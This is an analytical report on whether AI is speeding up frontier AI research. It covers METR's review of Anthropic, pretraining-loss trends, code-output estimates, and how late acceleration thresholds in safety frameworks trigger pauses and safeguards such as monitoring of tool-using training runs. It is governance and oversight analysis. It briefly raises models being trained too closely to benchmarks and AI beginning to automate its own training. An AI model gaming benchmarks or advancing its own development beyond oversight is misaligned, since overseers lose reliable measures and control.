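The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so it can place models that took different tests on one scale. Steady progress appears as a roughly straight line over time.

As a simple example, the scores Anthropic published for its own models rose by 15.5 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, and by 28.8 points a year from then until Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Progress was therefore 1.86 times as fast in the second period.

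The estimated speedup depends heavily on where the old line ends. If the break comes one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6, the slopes are 15.7 and 67.4, and the speedup is about 4.3. The new line then covers only two months, and the unusually strong model at its end almost entirely determines its slope.

Analysts also have to check whether the trend has changed. Epoch AI did this for four measures of progress by comparing how well different curves fitted the data. Three sped up in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, which is built from machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not been training for the conditions of that test, which allows five attempts and no outside tools. So an index can speed up because companies have trained hard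 on the kind of task it contains, while progress elsewhere continues at the same rate.

Dividing slopes is also accurate only if a point represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Suppose models used to gain 15 points a year and now gain 30, but the index overstates the difficulty of the newest tasks, so that a point near the top represents only 70% as much progress as one lower down. The 30 points then equal 21 of the old ones, and the speedup is 1.4 rather than 2.

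### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR applied this method to Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, and published its assessment on November 5. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team interviewed about 15 employees. The team also studied scores for released and unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staffing data and staff surveys.

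The main analysis used Anthropic's version of the ECI, called AECI, which covers tasks whose answers a grader can check. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR wrote, in a passage that Chan and Huamani quote, that Anthropic seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

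The true uncertainty is wider than that interval, which allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which means almost no acceleration, to 2.9, which means the pace has almost tripled. Most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

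Adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, according to Lorica. One likely reason is that Anthropic progressed fairly slowly before late 2025, which makes its later rise look steeper. The pooled figure may be more useful for judging how much time society has to adapt.

Another doubt is whether the slope changed or the models jumped once. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. The newest unreleased models make that argument hard to defend because they continue along the steeper line. Adding them also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier.

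Progress may have both jumped and sped up. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a steeper line, whose slope is 1.63 times the old one. Starting the new line ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the model, raises this to 1.69. dprkay suspects that the speedup was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. These are one commenter's fits to a published graph, but they account for the jump more naturally than two plain lines do.

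| Estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | METR's main analysis, with Anthropic's models only |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | The same analysis, allowing for error in the models' scores |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks |
| 1.4 | Models from other developers included |
| 1.6 to 1.7 | dprkay's fits, with a one-time jump as well as a new slope |

Most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Their judgment drew on more than the index, including evidence that Anthropic redacted, so readers who have only the published numbers have reason to be less sure than METR.

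The judgment covers "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a model can grade. METR warned that progress on messier work might not have sped up as much. Anthropic may also have trained its models too closely to the benchmarks, which would raise their scores more than their ability.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. AI systems were not yet doing the most important parts of model training on their own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this could happen soon.

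### How much of the speedup AI caused

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. That leaves better methods, which could come from AI assistance, a larger staff, or ideas that happened to pay off at the same time.

The team estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but stressed that this figure was subjective and substantially uncertain. If the overall pace has doubled, the extra speed is 1 and AI's share of it is 0.8, so realized acceleration, R, is about 1.8. With an overall speedup of 1.3, R would be 1.24, and with a speedup of 3 it would be 2.6. The uncertainty about the total therefore matters more than the uncertainty about AI's share, unless the 80% is badly wrong.

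METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the trend first bent, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third, whom dprkay quotes from the report, favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

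The best rival explanation comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running page of short posts. After METR's report appeared, nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's models had begun improving about twice as fast on the ECI in 2024, when the company started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning (a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers). Nobody credited AI assistance for that speedup, because coding agents were still weak. Anthropic's models showed no speedup then but had one of about the same size in late 2025, so Anthropic may just have been getting the same gain from the same method a year later.

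This explanation fits the public graph well. It would also explain why the speedup shrinks when other developers' models are included, since their trend already contained the earlier gain. It is consistent with METR's view of late 2025, but differs from METR's account of why progress was still fast in October 2026. METR's reasons for crediting AI are in the redacted part of its report. The index alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, because both predict one bend followed by a steeper line. A further upward bend would be evidence that AI is the cause, since a method that a company adopts once should not keep making progress faster.

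### Pretraining loss

A second kind of evidence comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text before reinforcement learning begins. The measure is the loss, or log-perplexity, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, averaged over all the tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

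loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed loss as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out set of code from OpenAI's codebase.

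METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2% a year under the older trend and about 17% a year under the newer one. Other ways of fitting the lines give speedups of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

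The sevenfold ratio is so large partly because the old slope was close to zero, so it does not mean that research is going seven times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss although they were nearly three years apart. If OpenAI's loss had fallen by 0.05 a year in that period, the recent decline would be only about three times as steep as the earlier one.

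The change also has a plausible ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once. The bend coincides with a model from about March 2026 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described in similar terms. gw does not claim to be certain, only that other explanations have to be more convincing than this one. That seems right, because a company that clears a backlog will see its loss fall quickly for a while whether or not AI is doing the research.

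Some of the bend may come from the measurement itself. Mowshowitz is concerned that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. If a newer model uses longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so the model's loss per token can rise even though the model is no worse. The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

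The strongest reason for caution is that neither capability index, the ECI or METR's own, shows a bend that matches the one in OpenAI's loss. In a December 5 note summarized by Techkoll, METR researchers suggested that this may be because models also differ in how well they use a long written answer, and OpenAI's models have gained from this and from pretraining in different proportions over time. A company that shifts effort from reinforcement learning to pretraining could therefore speed up the fall in loss without speeding up its models' overall progress.

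Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the ECI and almost no change in loss, so loss misses much of what makes models capable. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and that the two series cannot be compared directly because they use different data. This is weak evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation, since a late start on reinforcement learning would not speed up pretraining progress.

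### Code output

Evidence from daily work is available much sooner, but it measures the acceleration that a threshold is about less directly. The most quoted figure is the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merge each day. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

Kwa estimated how much eight times the code would raise a researcher's total output. In the simplest version, Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend about half their time coding, so output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else. If AI helps only with code, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

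The obvious objection is that code may not be worth much without the thinking that goes with it. Kwa therefore let the answer vary with σ, a number for how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work:

U = (½u^(σ−1) + ½)^(1/(σ−1))

u is how much faster AI makes the coding, and U is how much faster it makes the researcher overall. Researchers also move their time to where it is most useful, which changes how much code they write. The table shows what must be true for code output to rise exactly eightfold.

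| σ | Speedup on coding (u) | Share of time spent coding | Overall speedup (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code is a poor substitute) | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 (the simplest version) | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 (code is a good substitute) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

The values in the last column hardly change. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so they produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough.

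This estimate is weakest in assuming that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as one in 2023. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If we use the middle of that range, about 1.8, eight times as many lines amounts to only about 4.4 times as much code, and the overall speedup falls to 2.1. Nate Rush of METR, who commented on a draft, thought it possible that AI-written code was 1.5 times as long and that half of it had very little value, in which case the speedup would be about 1.6.

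Kwa argues that longer code can't explain most of the rise in code output per person after the end of 2025. Output was 2.5 times the old level at that point, when AI already wrote most of the code, then 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. For longer code to explain most of that rise, models would have had to suddenly become much wordier, and anecdotally they did not. The argument is weaker against low-value code, which people may well write more of as it gets easier to produce. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

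Even if the estimate that researchers work 2.5 times as fast were firm, research would not go 2.5 times as fast, because experiments also need chips. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speedup of research is the researchers' speedup raised to the power 0.55 if computing power stays the same. By this rule, research would go about 1.7 times as fast, and researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of research.

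### What staff say about themselves

Anthropic employees have reported much larger speedups. In informal Slack polls in October, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. They voted with emoji reactions, and Brinsa reports that METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

An earlier self-reported figure for Claude Mythos Preview was a fourfold increase in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this is very unlikely, because Anthropic would have to be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but staff who could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. People who report a fourfold speedup are probably thinking of the tasks they gave to the model.

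Cotra works backwards from a doubling of overall progress and estimates how much faster researchers would have to be. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so after several months of fast progress the required speedup in labour might be about ten times.

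Cotra remarks that ten is surprisingly close to the 12 that staff reported. But Cotra calls the ten very uncertain, and each step of the calculation could easily be off by a factor of two. The calculation also starts from METR's finding that progress has doubled, so it can't confirm that finding. At most, the match shows that the doubling is consistent with the polls.

### The developer trials

The main reason for distrusting self-reported speedups is a 2025 experiment by METR. Experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but METR found that it had made them 19% slower.

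METR found the slowdown with models from early 2025, and its follow-up found that newer models speed developers up materially. The original result is still evidence that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. Anthropic's staff have far more practice with AI than those developers had, which should make their estimates more accurate, but an emoji poll still collects estimates and doesn't measure acceleration.

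By February 2026 the trial method had stopped working. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they did not want to do that work without AI. The tasks left in the study were therefore the ones where AI helped least, and the true speedup was probably larger than the data showed. Many developers also ran several agents at once, so the time a task took no longer measured how much work they had put into it.

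METR has been trying other sources of evidence. One of its *Notes* uses 5,305 records of its own staff's sessions with a coding agent to estimate an upper limit on productivity gains. Another separates human from AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A third examines whether the rate of published discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and computer security has risen. Companies cannot redact the speedrun records or published discoveries, but these sources don't cover research that companies keep to themselves.

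### Which measures come first

The measures in this section range from leading indicators, which are available before faster progress shows in finished models, to lagging indicators, which appear only afterwards. The earliest measures are also the least reliable guides to the pace of progress.

| Measure | When it is available | Leading or lagging |
|---|---|---|
| How much staff use models | Within days | Leading |
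| Code output | Within weeks | Leading |
| Staff reports of their own speedup | At any time | Leading, but unreliable |
| Developer trials | After months of work | Leading in principle, but slow to run |
| Pretraining loss | When a model finishes pretraining | Lags the research, but comes before the finished model |
| Capability index with unreleased models | When a model is ready for testing | Lagging |
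| Capability index with public models only | After release | Lagging, by the most |

dprkay estimates from an OpenAI graph that daily spending on AI by the company's heaviest-using researchers roughly doubled in five weeks in the summer of 2026, to about $7,500 for a researcher at the 90th percentile. That shows adoption rising, but the extra spending might go to research that would have worked anyway, or to code nobody needs. Code output is a weak measure of acceleration for the same reason.

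Loss is the earliest measure here that describes a model rather than the people building it. A company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, but only after doing the research that went into pretraining. An index can't be calculated until after that later training, and outsiders who rely on public models wait even longer. METR avoided part of this delay by dating unreleased models from the day most of Anthropic's staff could use them, which put them on the same timeline as the public ones.

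## How late does an observed-acceleration trigger fire?

A trigger that waits for observed acceleration can easily fire a year after a model starts to speed up research. If the model has doubled the pace, the company may by then have made progress that would have taken nearly two years at the baseline pace. With OpenAI's lagging indicator, the company could have made from one to almost four years of baseline progress, depending on what OpenAI means by "several months".

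### Where the time goes

The delay begins when a model becomes able to help with research, because staff need time to learn what it can do and reorganize their work around it, which takes months even at the companies that make the models. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, yet in August it led only 26% of the company's research and development. At OpenAI, which measures adoption differently, the research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday by mid-August, according to a September article in Fortune (2026).

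The extra work then has to produce results, but many experiments fail, and a method that works may have to wait for the next big training run. OpenAI's example implies a new generation about every twenty weeks in 2024, so a discovery that just missed one model could wait almost five months for the next. The new model's scores become available even later, especially to outsiders.

A single new score is rarely enough to show whether progress has sped up. Suppose a capability index rises 15 points a year and models typically land within 3 points of the trend line. If the pace doubles, new models pull ahead of the old line by 1.25 points a month. After two months their lead is 2.5 points, which could be chance. The lead takes almost five months to reach 6 points, twice the usual scatter. At 1.5 times the old pace, reaching the same lead would take almost ten months, and at 5 times the old pace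 it would take about five weeks.

Anthropic ran into this problem in the spring of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview scored almost 6 points above the company's old trend, about five months ahead of schedule. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only about 1 point above that trend. It was weaker than Mythos Preview and did not advance the frontier, so its score neither confirmed nor refuted the jump.

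Revenue growth was just as hard to interpret. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in the first part of 2026. But Anthropic's revenue had been growing about 10x a year and OpenAI's only 3x to 4x, so total growth would speed up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company grew any faster.

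Next, the company has to decide what the trend means. METR later dated the change in Anthropic's pace to October 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic still estimated, with low confidence, that its models were improving at a steady rate. By April, its own scores showed progress at 1.86 times the earlier pace. In late September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at a factor of 1.5 or more (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold. The trend took about six months to appear in Anthropic's scores, and the decision came about seven months after that.

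One likely reason for the second wait is that Anthropic also has to judge how much of a speedup came from automation. METR took almost three months to examine that question and others. Sixteen weeks after July 15, METR published its view that Anthropic's models of that date might already have crossed the threshold.

These dates probably overstate the delay somewhat because, according to METR, AI may have become the main cause of the speedup only some months after it began. Still, Anthropic has acknowledged that it recognized a past acceleration only afterwards.

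The last step is to build the safeguards. Anthropic took more than seven months to build a system that tests its biological-weapons safeguards by attacking them. OpenAI had to build some protections after the need for them had become obvious. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI spent several weeks better isolating its research systems and extending its monitoring, which had not covered all training runs in which models used tools.

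Faster research shortens some of these steps, since a company that trains models more often also gets new scores more often. It does much less to speed up an outside review or the rebuilding of a computer network, so the company makes more progress during those steps as its pace rises.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A company finishes a model that could double the pace of AI progress, so P = 2. Adoption rises evenly from none to full over four months and stays there. Analysts recognize the trend at month twelve.

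During the first four months, the pace climbs evenly from 1 to 2 and averages 1.5, so the company makes 4 × 1.5 = 6 baseline months of progress. Over the next eight months, the pace is 2, so it makes another 8 × 2 = 16. The total is 22 baseline months of progress in 12 months, 10 more than the company would have made without the model.

At the 9x a year in Anthropic's example, the ten extra months bring the total to 22 months of progress and the gain to about 56x.

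After the trend is recognized, the table adds one month for the company to reach a decision and seven more to build the safeguards. It assumes that research continues at the doubled pace throughout.

| Month | What has happened | Progress so far, in months at the baseline pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model is ready, and nobody uses it yet | 0 |
| 4 | Adoption is complete | 6 |
| 8 | The first model built with the new results is ready for testing | 14 |
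| 12 | Analysts recognize the trend | 22 |
| 13 | The company decides that it has met its threshold | 24 |
| 20 | The safeguards are ready | 38 |

The company makes 14 of those 38 months of progress while it builds the safeguards. It can keep the total at about 24 by stopping the research the safeguards are meant to cover until they are ready. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. OpenAI's framework requires a halt at the Critical level, while Anthropic's research threshold does not automatically require one. With a trigger this late, that difference could matter more than whether the company recognizes the trend a few months earlier or later.

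### Faster and slower adoption

The effect of adoption speed depends on what determines when the acceleration is recognized. If a company reviews the evidence on a fixed date, faster adoption allows more progress before the review. If analysts instead need a certain amount of data from after adoption is complete, slower adoption allows more progress before recognition, because the company gradually speeds up while they wait. The table shows both cases for the same illustrative model.

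| Months to full adoption | Progress by month 12 | Extra progress | Recognition 8 months after full adoption | Progress by then | Extra progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5 | 11.5 | Month 9 | 17.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 10 | Month 12 | 22 | 10 |
| 8 | 20 | 8 | Month 16 | 28 | 12 |
| 12 | 18 | 6 | Month 20 | 34 | 14 |

The second case seems closer to what happened at Anthropic, where people kept arguing about the trend until several models had confirmed it. Slow adoption also makes the trend harder to see, because a gradual curve has no obvious bend. The real delay might therefore be longer than the table shows.

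Adoption may also level off below 100%. If it stops at 80%, realized acceleration settles at 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. The company then gains 9.6 extra months of progress every year, but a trigger that requires an observed doubling never fires.

### OpenAI's lagging indicator

The lagging indicator for OpenAI's Critical level requires progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for "several months", so each of those months brings five months of progress at the 2024 pace.

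| Meaning of "several months" | Progress at the 2024 pace | Extra progress | Generations of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 months | 12 months | About 3 |
| 6 months | 30 months | 24 months | 6 or 7 |
| 9 months | 45 months | 36 months | About 10 |

On the middle reading, the company would take six or seven steps as large as the one from o1 to o3 before its framework required it to halt development.

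*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that about three years of progress would accumulate before the trigger fired. It assumes that "several" months means six and that the pace stops rising once it reaches 5x. It calls these assumptions charitable, since a company that had reached 5x would probably go on to 10x or 20x.

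The figure of three years is slightly high if only the six months at 5x count, because they bring 30 months of progress. The post also mentions the climb from 1x to 5x, which would make up the difference if the pace rose evenly over two months, averaging 3x and adding 6 months of progress. The post doesn't state how long the climb would take. If it took a year at the same average pace, it would add 36 months of progress, for a total of 66 months in a year and a half.

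In that slower scenario, the pace would reach 2x after three months, when the company had made only 4.5 months of progress. Even if analysts took eight more months to confirm the doubling, Anthropic's pace threshold could apply at month eleven, compared with month eighteen for OpenAI's lagging indicator.

The best reply to the post is that OpenAI's threshold also has a leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, which doesn't depend on a speedup. A company would probably have such an agent well before it reached a sustained 5x. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve 3x a year, so going five times as fast means a combined yearly gain of 3^10. If computing power still supplies only 3x, algorithms have to supply 3^9, which is nine years of algorithmic progress in one. By the rule Cotra uses, the researchers' labour would then have to speed up by nine squared,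 or 81 times. It is hard to see how that could happen unless AI systems were already better than people at most of the research.

The post dismisses the leading indicator, a model that does AI research better than the best humans, as too late a warning. Its more serious objection is that OpenAI gives no benchmark or method for recognizing such a model. If OpenAI can't tell from tests that it has one, it may end up relying on the speedup as proof, and then the arithmetic for the lagging indicator applies to the leading one too. The saturation of Anthropic's research tests suggests this could well happen.

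OpenAI could also read "sustainably" as a forecast, so that a model would qualify after its first four-week generation if the company judged that the pace could continue. That would cut the wait to about twenty weeks of progress. But OpenAI calls the test a lagging indicator, which suggests that it expected the months to pass first.

OpenAI also wants to be well into its preparations for Critical by the time a model reaches High. This answers part of the criticism, because a late halt does less harm if the safeguards are nearly ready. But only the security controls are required at High, so the company could fall behind on the other work without breaching its framework.

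The post also argues that nobody could measure the lagging indicator, because OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor a way to compare releases. It infers that a 5x acceleration might already lie within the measurement error, since Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly pretraining algorithms improve has a confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That inference goes too far, because the interval spans a factor of about three, and METR's main analysis of Anthropic could distinguish even a doubling from no change. A fivefold speedup would be much easier to detect. The lack of a definition still matters when a company has to decide whether it has reached 5x or only 3.5x.

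The post proposes that OpenAI halt development when a model's time horizon reaches two months. METR defines the time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The post reports that the horizon was doubling about every three and a half months and estimates that this left roughly two years to prepare. The main advantage of this trigger is that it doesn't wait for a speedup. But if AI doubled the pace of progress, the two years would shrink to about one. A test that understated what the model could do would also make the halt late.

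OpenAI may change the wording, since it said in its August statement that it would revise its framework to bring the new safeguards together and better reflect the abilities of future models.

### If acceleration feeds on itself

The worked example holds the pace at 2 from month four onward, which assumes that the company's models keep improving. If the company used the same model throughout, Cotra's reasoning implies that it would run short of easy ideas. The speedup would then fade, and the company would make less than 22 months of progress by month twelve.

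The pace could also rise further, because each model helps to build a better one. Suppose that it climbs evenly from 2 at month four to 4 at month twelve. Those eight months then add 24 months of progress instead of 16, for a total of 30. If the pace keeps climbing at the same rate, the next eight months, which the company in the table needed to decide on and build its safeguards, add 40 months of progress. At a constant pace of 2, they would have added 16.

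If the pace of progress doubles and stays there, each month of delay brings two months of progress. With feedback, each month brings more progress than the one before. In this example, the thirteenth month brings about four months of progress and the twentieth about six.

A July 2026 METR note discusses whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself, which is still an open question. Anthropic has no obvious bottleneck, but that doesn't show that its progress will keep accelerating.

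It takes time to tell from observed progress which kind of acceleration is under way. In the example, a pace that stays at 2 and one that climbs towards 4 differ by only half a month of progress at month six, but by eight months at month twelve. Epoch AI chose between a straight line and one with a bend using a statistical criterion that accepts the bend only if the better fit justifies the added complexity. This helps keep analysts from mistaking noise for a bend, but they need more data before they accept one, and still more to tell a single bend from a curve that keeps steepening.

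### The case for waiting

Waiting still has advantages, mainly that early readings of a trend can be badly wrong. One reading of Anthropic's April scores gave a speedup of about 4.3, while METR's later figure was 1.9. A company that had acted on the first figure would have prepared for the pace to more than quadruple when it had roughly doubled.

Forecasts can also underestimate the speedup, as they mostly did in early 2026. A trigger that relied on those forecasts would have given false reassurance. Observation reduces both kinds of error because it replaces guesses about future models and adoption with existing scores, which other people can check if the company shares them.

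Earlier evidence tends to need more interpretation. Neither Kwa's disputed estimate from code output nor the staff survey that METR criticized would be a comfortable basis for halting a company's work.

A false alarm also wastes computing power and delays research. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors, and it reports that its stronger security has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The delayed work included safety and alignment research, which OpenAI prioritized when it began restoring paused projects. A company that responded this way to every promising model could lose its staff's support for the next alarm, which might be justified.

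Waiting is less necessary when a test can settle the question quickly. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have a critical level of ability in cyberattacks, and it immediately required monitoring whenever the model used tools. After more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1, 25 days later, that the model met the critical threshold. Nobody can test for a faster pace of research in that way, because the evidence consists of models that the company has yet to train.

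How sure a company should be of a forecast before acting on it depends on how much harm it would do by acting on a false alarm or by ignoring a real one. For example, suppose the company would lose two months of research by acting on a false alarm, and would allow the ten extra months of unprotected progress in the worked example by waiting when the alarm is real. If a lost month of research is as bad as an extra month of unprotected progress, the company should act once it thinks the chance of a real doubling is above 2 in 12, or about 17%. If the pace keeps climbing and waiting allows 18 extra months, the threshold falls to 10%. Someone who thinks a lost month of research is five times as bad as an extra month of unprotected progress would want to be 50% sure if waiting allows ten extra months, and about 36% sure if it allows 18.

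## How did Anthropic declare its threshold met in November 2026?

Anthropic declared its research threshold met on November 10, 2026, in a filing for its planned sale of shares. It said it based the decision on the progress it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. One day earlier, it had published a system card in which it judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Five days earlier, METR had published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before.

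A trigger based on expectations is useful mainly because it lets a company act early, but by the time Anthropic acted, most of METR's team already thought the pace had doubled.

### The August risk report

Anthropic's second risk report, published on August 14, covers the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It applied a threshold that version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect only since July 8, had made harder to meet.

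In its May review, METR asked Anthropic for earlier signs of acceleration than finished models can provide. In August, Anthropic used leading indicators and wrote that they pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2", Zinner reports. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup of 2025, but it also thought its models had become "a key factor in the faster trends" that continued into July 2026.

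This part of the report got little attention. Most press coverage led with Anthropic's higher estimate of the risk from misaligned models, and The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure was about biological-weapons filters. Axios mentioned that Anthropic was seeing signs of acceleration but was not slowing development broadly.

METR read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less sure. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. It also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa contrasts this sentence with the public wording. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

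The public sentence was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the difference is far too small to measure. With the 9x yearly gain in Anthropic's example, an acceleration of 1.97 gives about 76x in a year, and an acceleration of 2 gives 81x. Someone who read only "less than a factor of 2" could reasonably have pictured 1.3 or 1.5, which would give 17x or 27x. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

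That criticism seems fair. Anthropic can reply that it believed its estimate was probably too high, so "less than 2" was its honest best guess. But it could have published both the estimate and its doubts, which it included in the private version, without revealing anything about its methods.

METR published its review on November 5. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. It also reported that most of the relevant researchers, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

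These views are compatible, because a researcher who puts the chance of a crossing at 35% leans against it but still finds it plausible. Under the July policy, the threshold was met only if Anthropic observed or expected the doubling, and a 35% chance is hard to describe as an expectation.

If the July models had already crossed the threshold by July 15, Anthropic's determination came 118 days late. At twice the baseline pace, the company would have made nearly eight months of baseline progress in that time.

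### What Anthropic published in September

On September 1, Anthropic released a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. The company rated the risk from automated research as low because the model was still well below Anthropic's human researchers and engineers, and because its ability to speed up the company's research was "in line with current trends". Anthropic said METR's external testing had produced consistent findings.

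The comparison with human researchers is clear evidence that the threshold was not met by the replacement route. The comparison with current trends is much weaker evidence about the pace route, because the threshold depends on how steep the current trend is compared with the old one. If a company's progress has sped up from 15 index points a year to 28, each new model could match the current trend while the company progresses at nearly twice its former speed.

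Later cards gave numerical estimates. One in late September was at least 1.5, and a later one, in a card for a Haiku model that Mowshowitz mentions, was about 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 followed in November.

The published estimates rose towards a figure that Anthropic's private report had already implied in August. The rise is weak evidence, because the estimates probably come from different methods, but it is roughly what one would expect if the leading indicators had been right in the summer and the slower index measures later caught up. That would favour using leading indicators over waiting for the index to confirm them.

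### Three versions of the prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. The statement includes a prospectus with a section on risks, and the company can amend it several times before the sale. Anthropic filed three versions in fifteen days.

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its rate of development until after it had happened.

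Anthropic filed its first amendment on November 2, mainly to add its third-quarter results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) noted that the risk section had also changed. Anthropic now wrote that, based on its internal estimates and its expectations for future models, it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It also wrote that it had "in the past not identified" a significant acceleration until after it had happened, which it had previously described only as a possibility.

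Anthropic filed the second amendment, *S-1/A-2*, on November 10. In this draft prospectus for the sale of about 825 million shares, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

| Filing | On noticing an acceleration | On the threshold |
|---|---|---|
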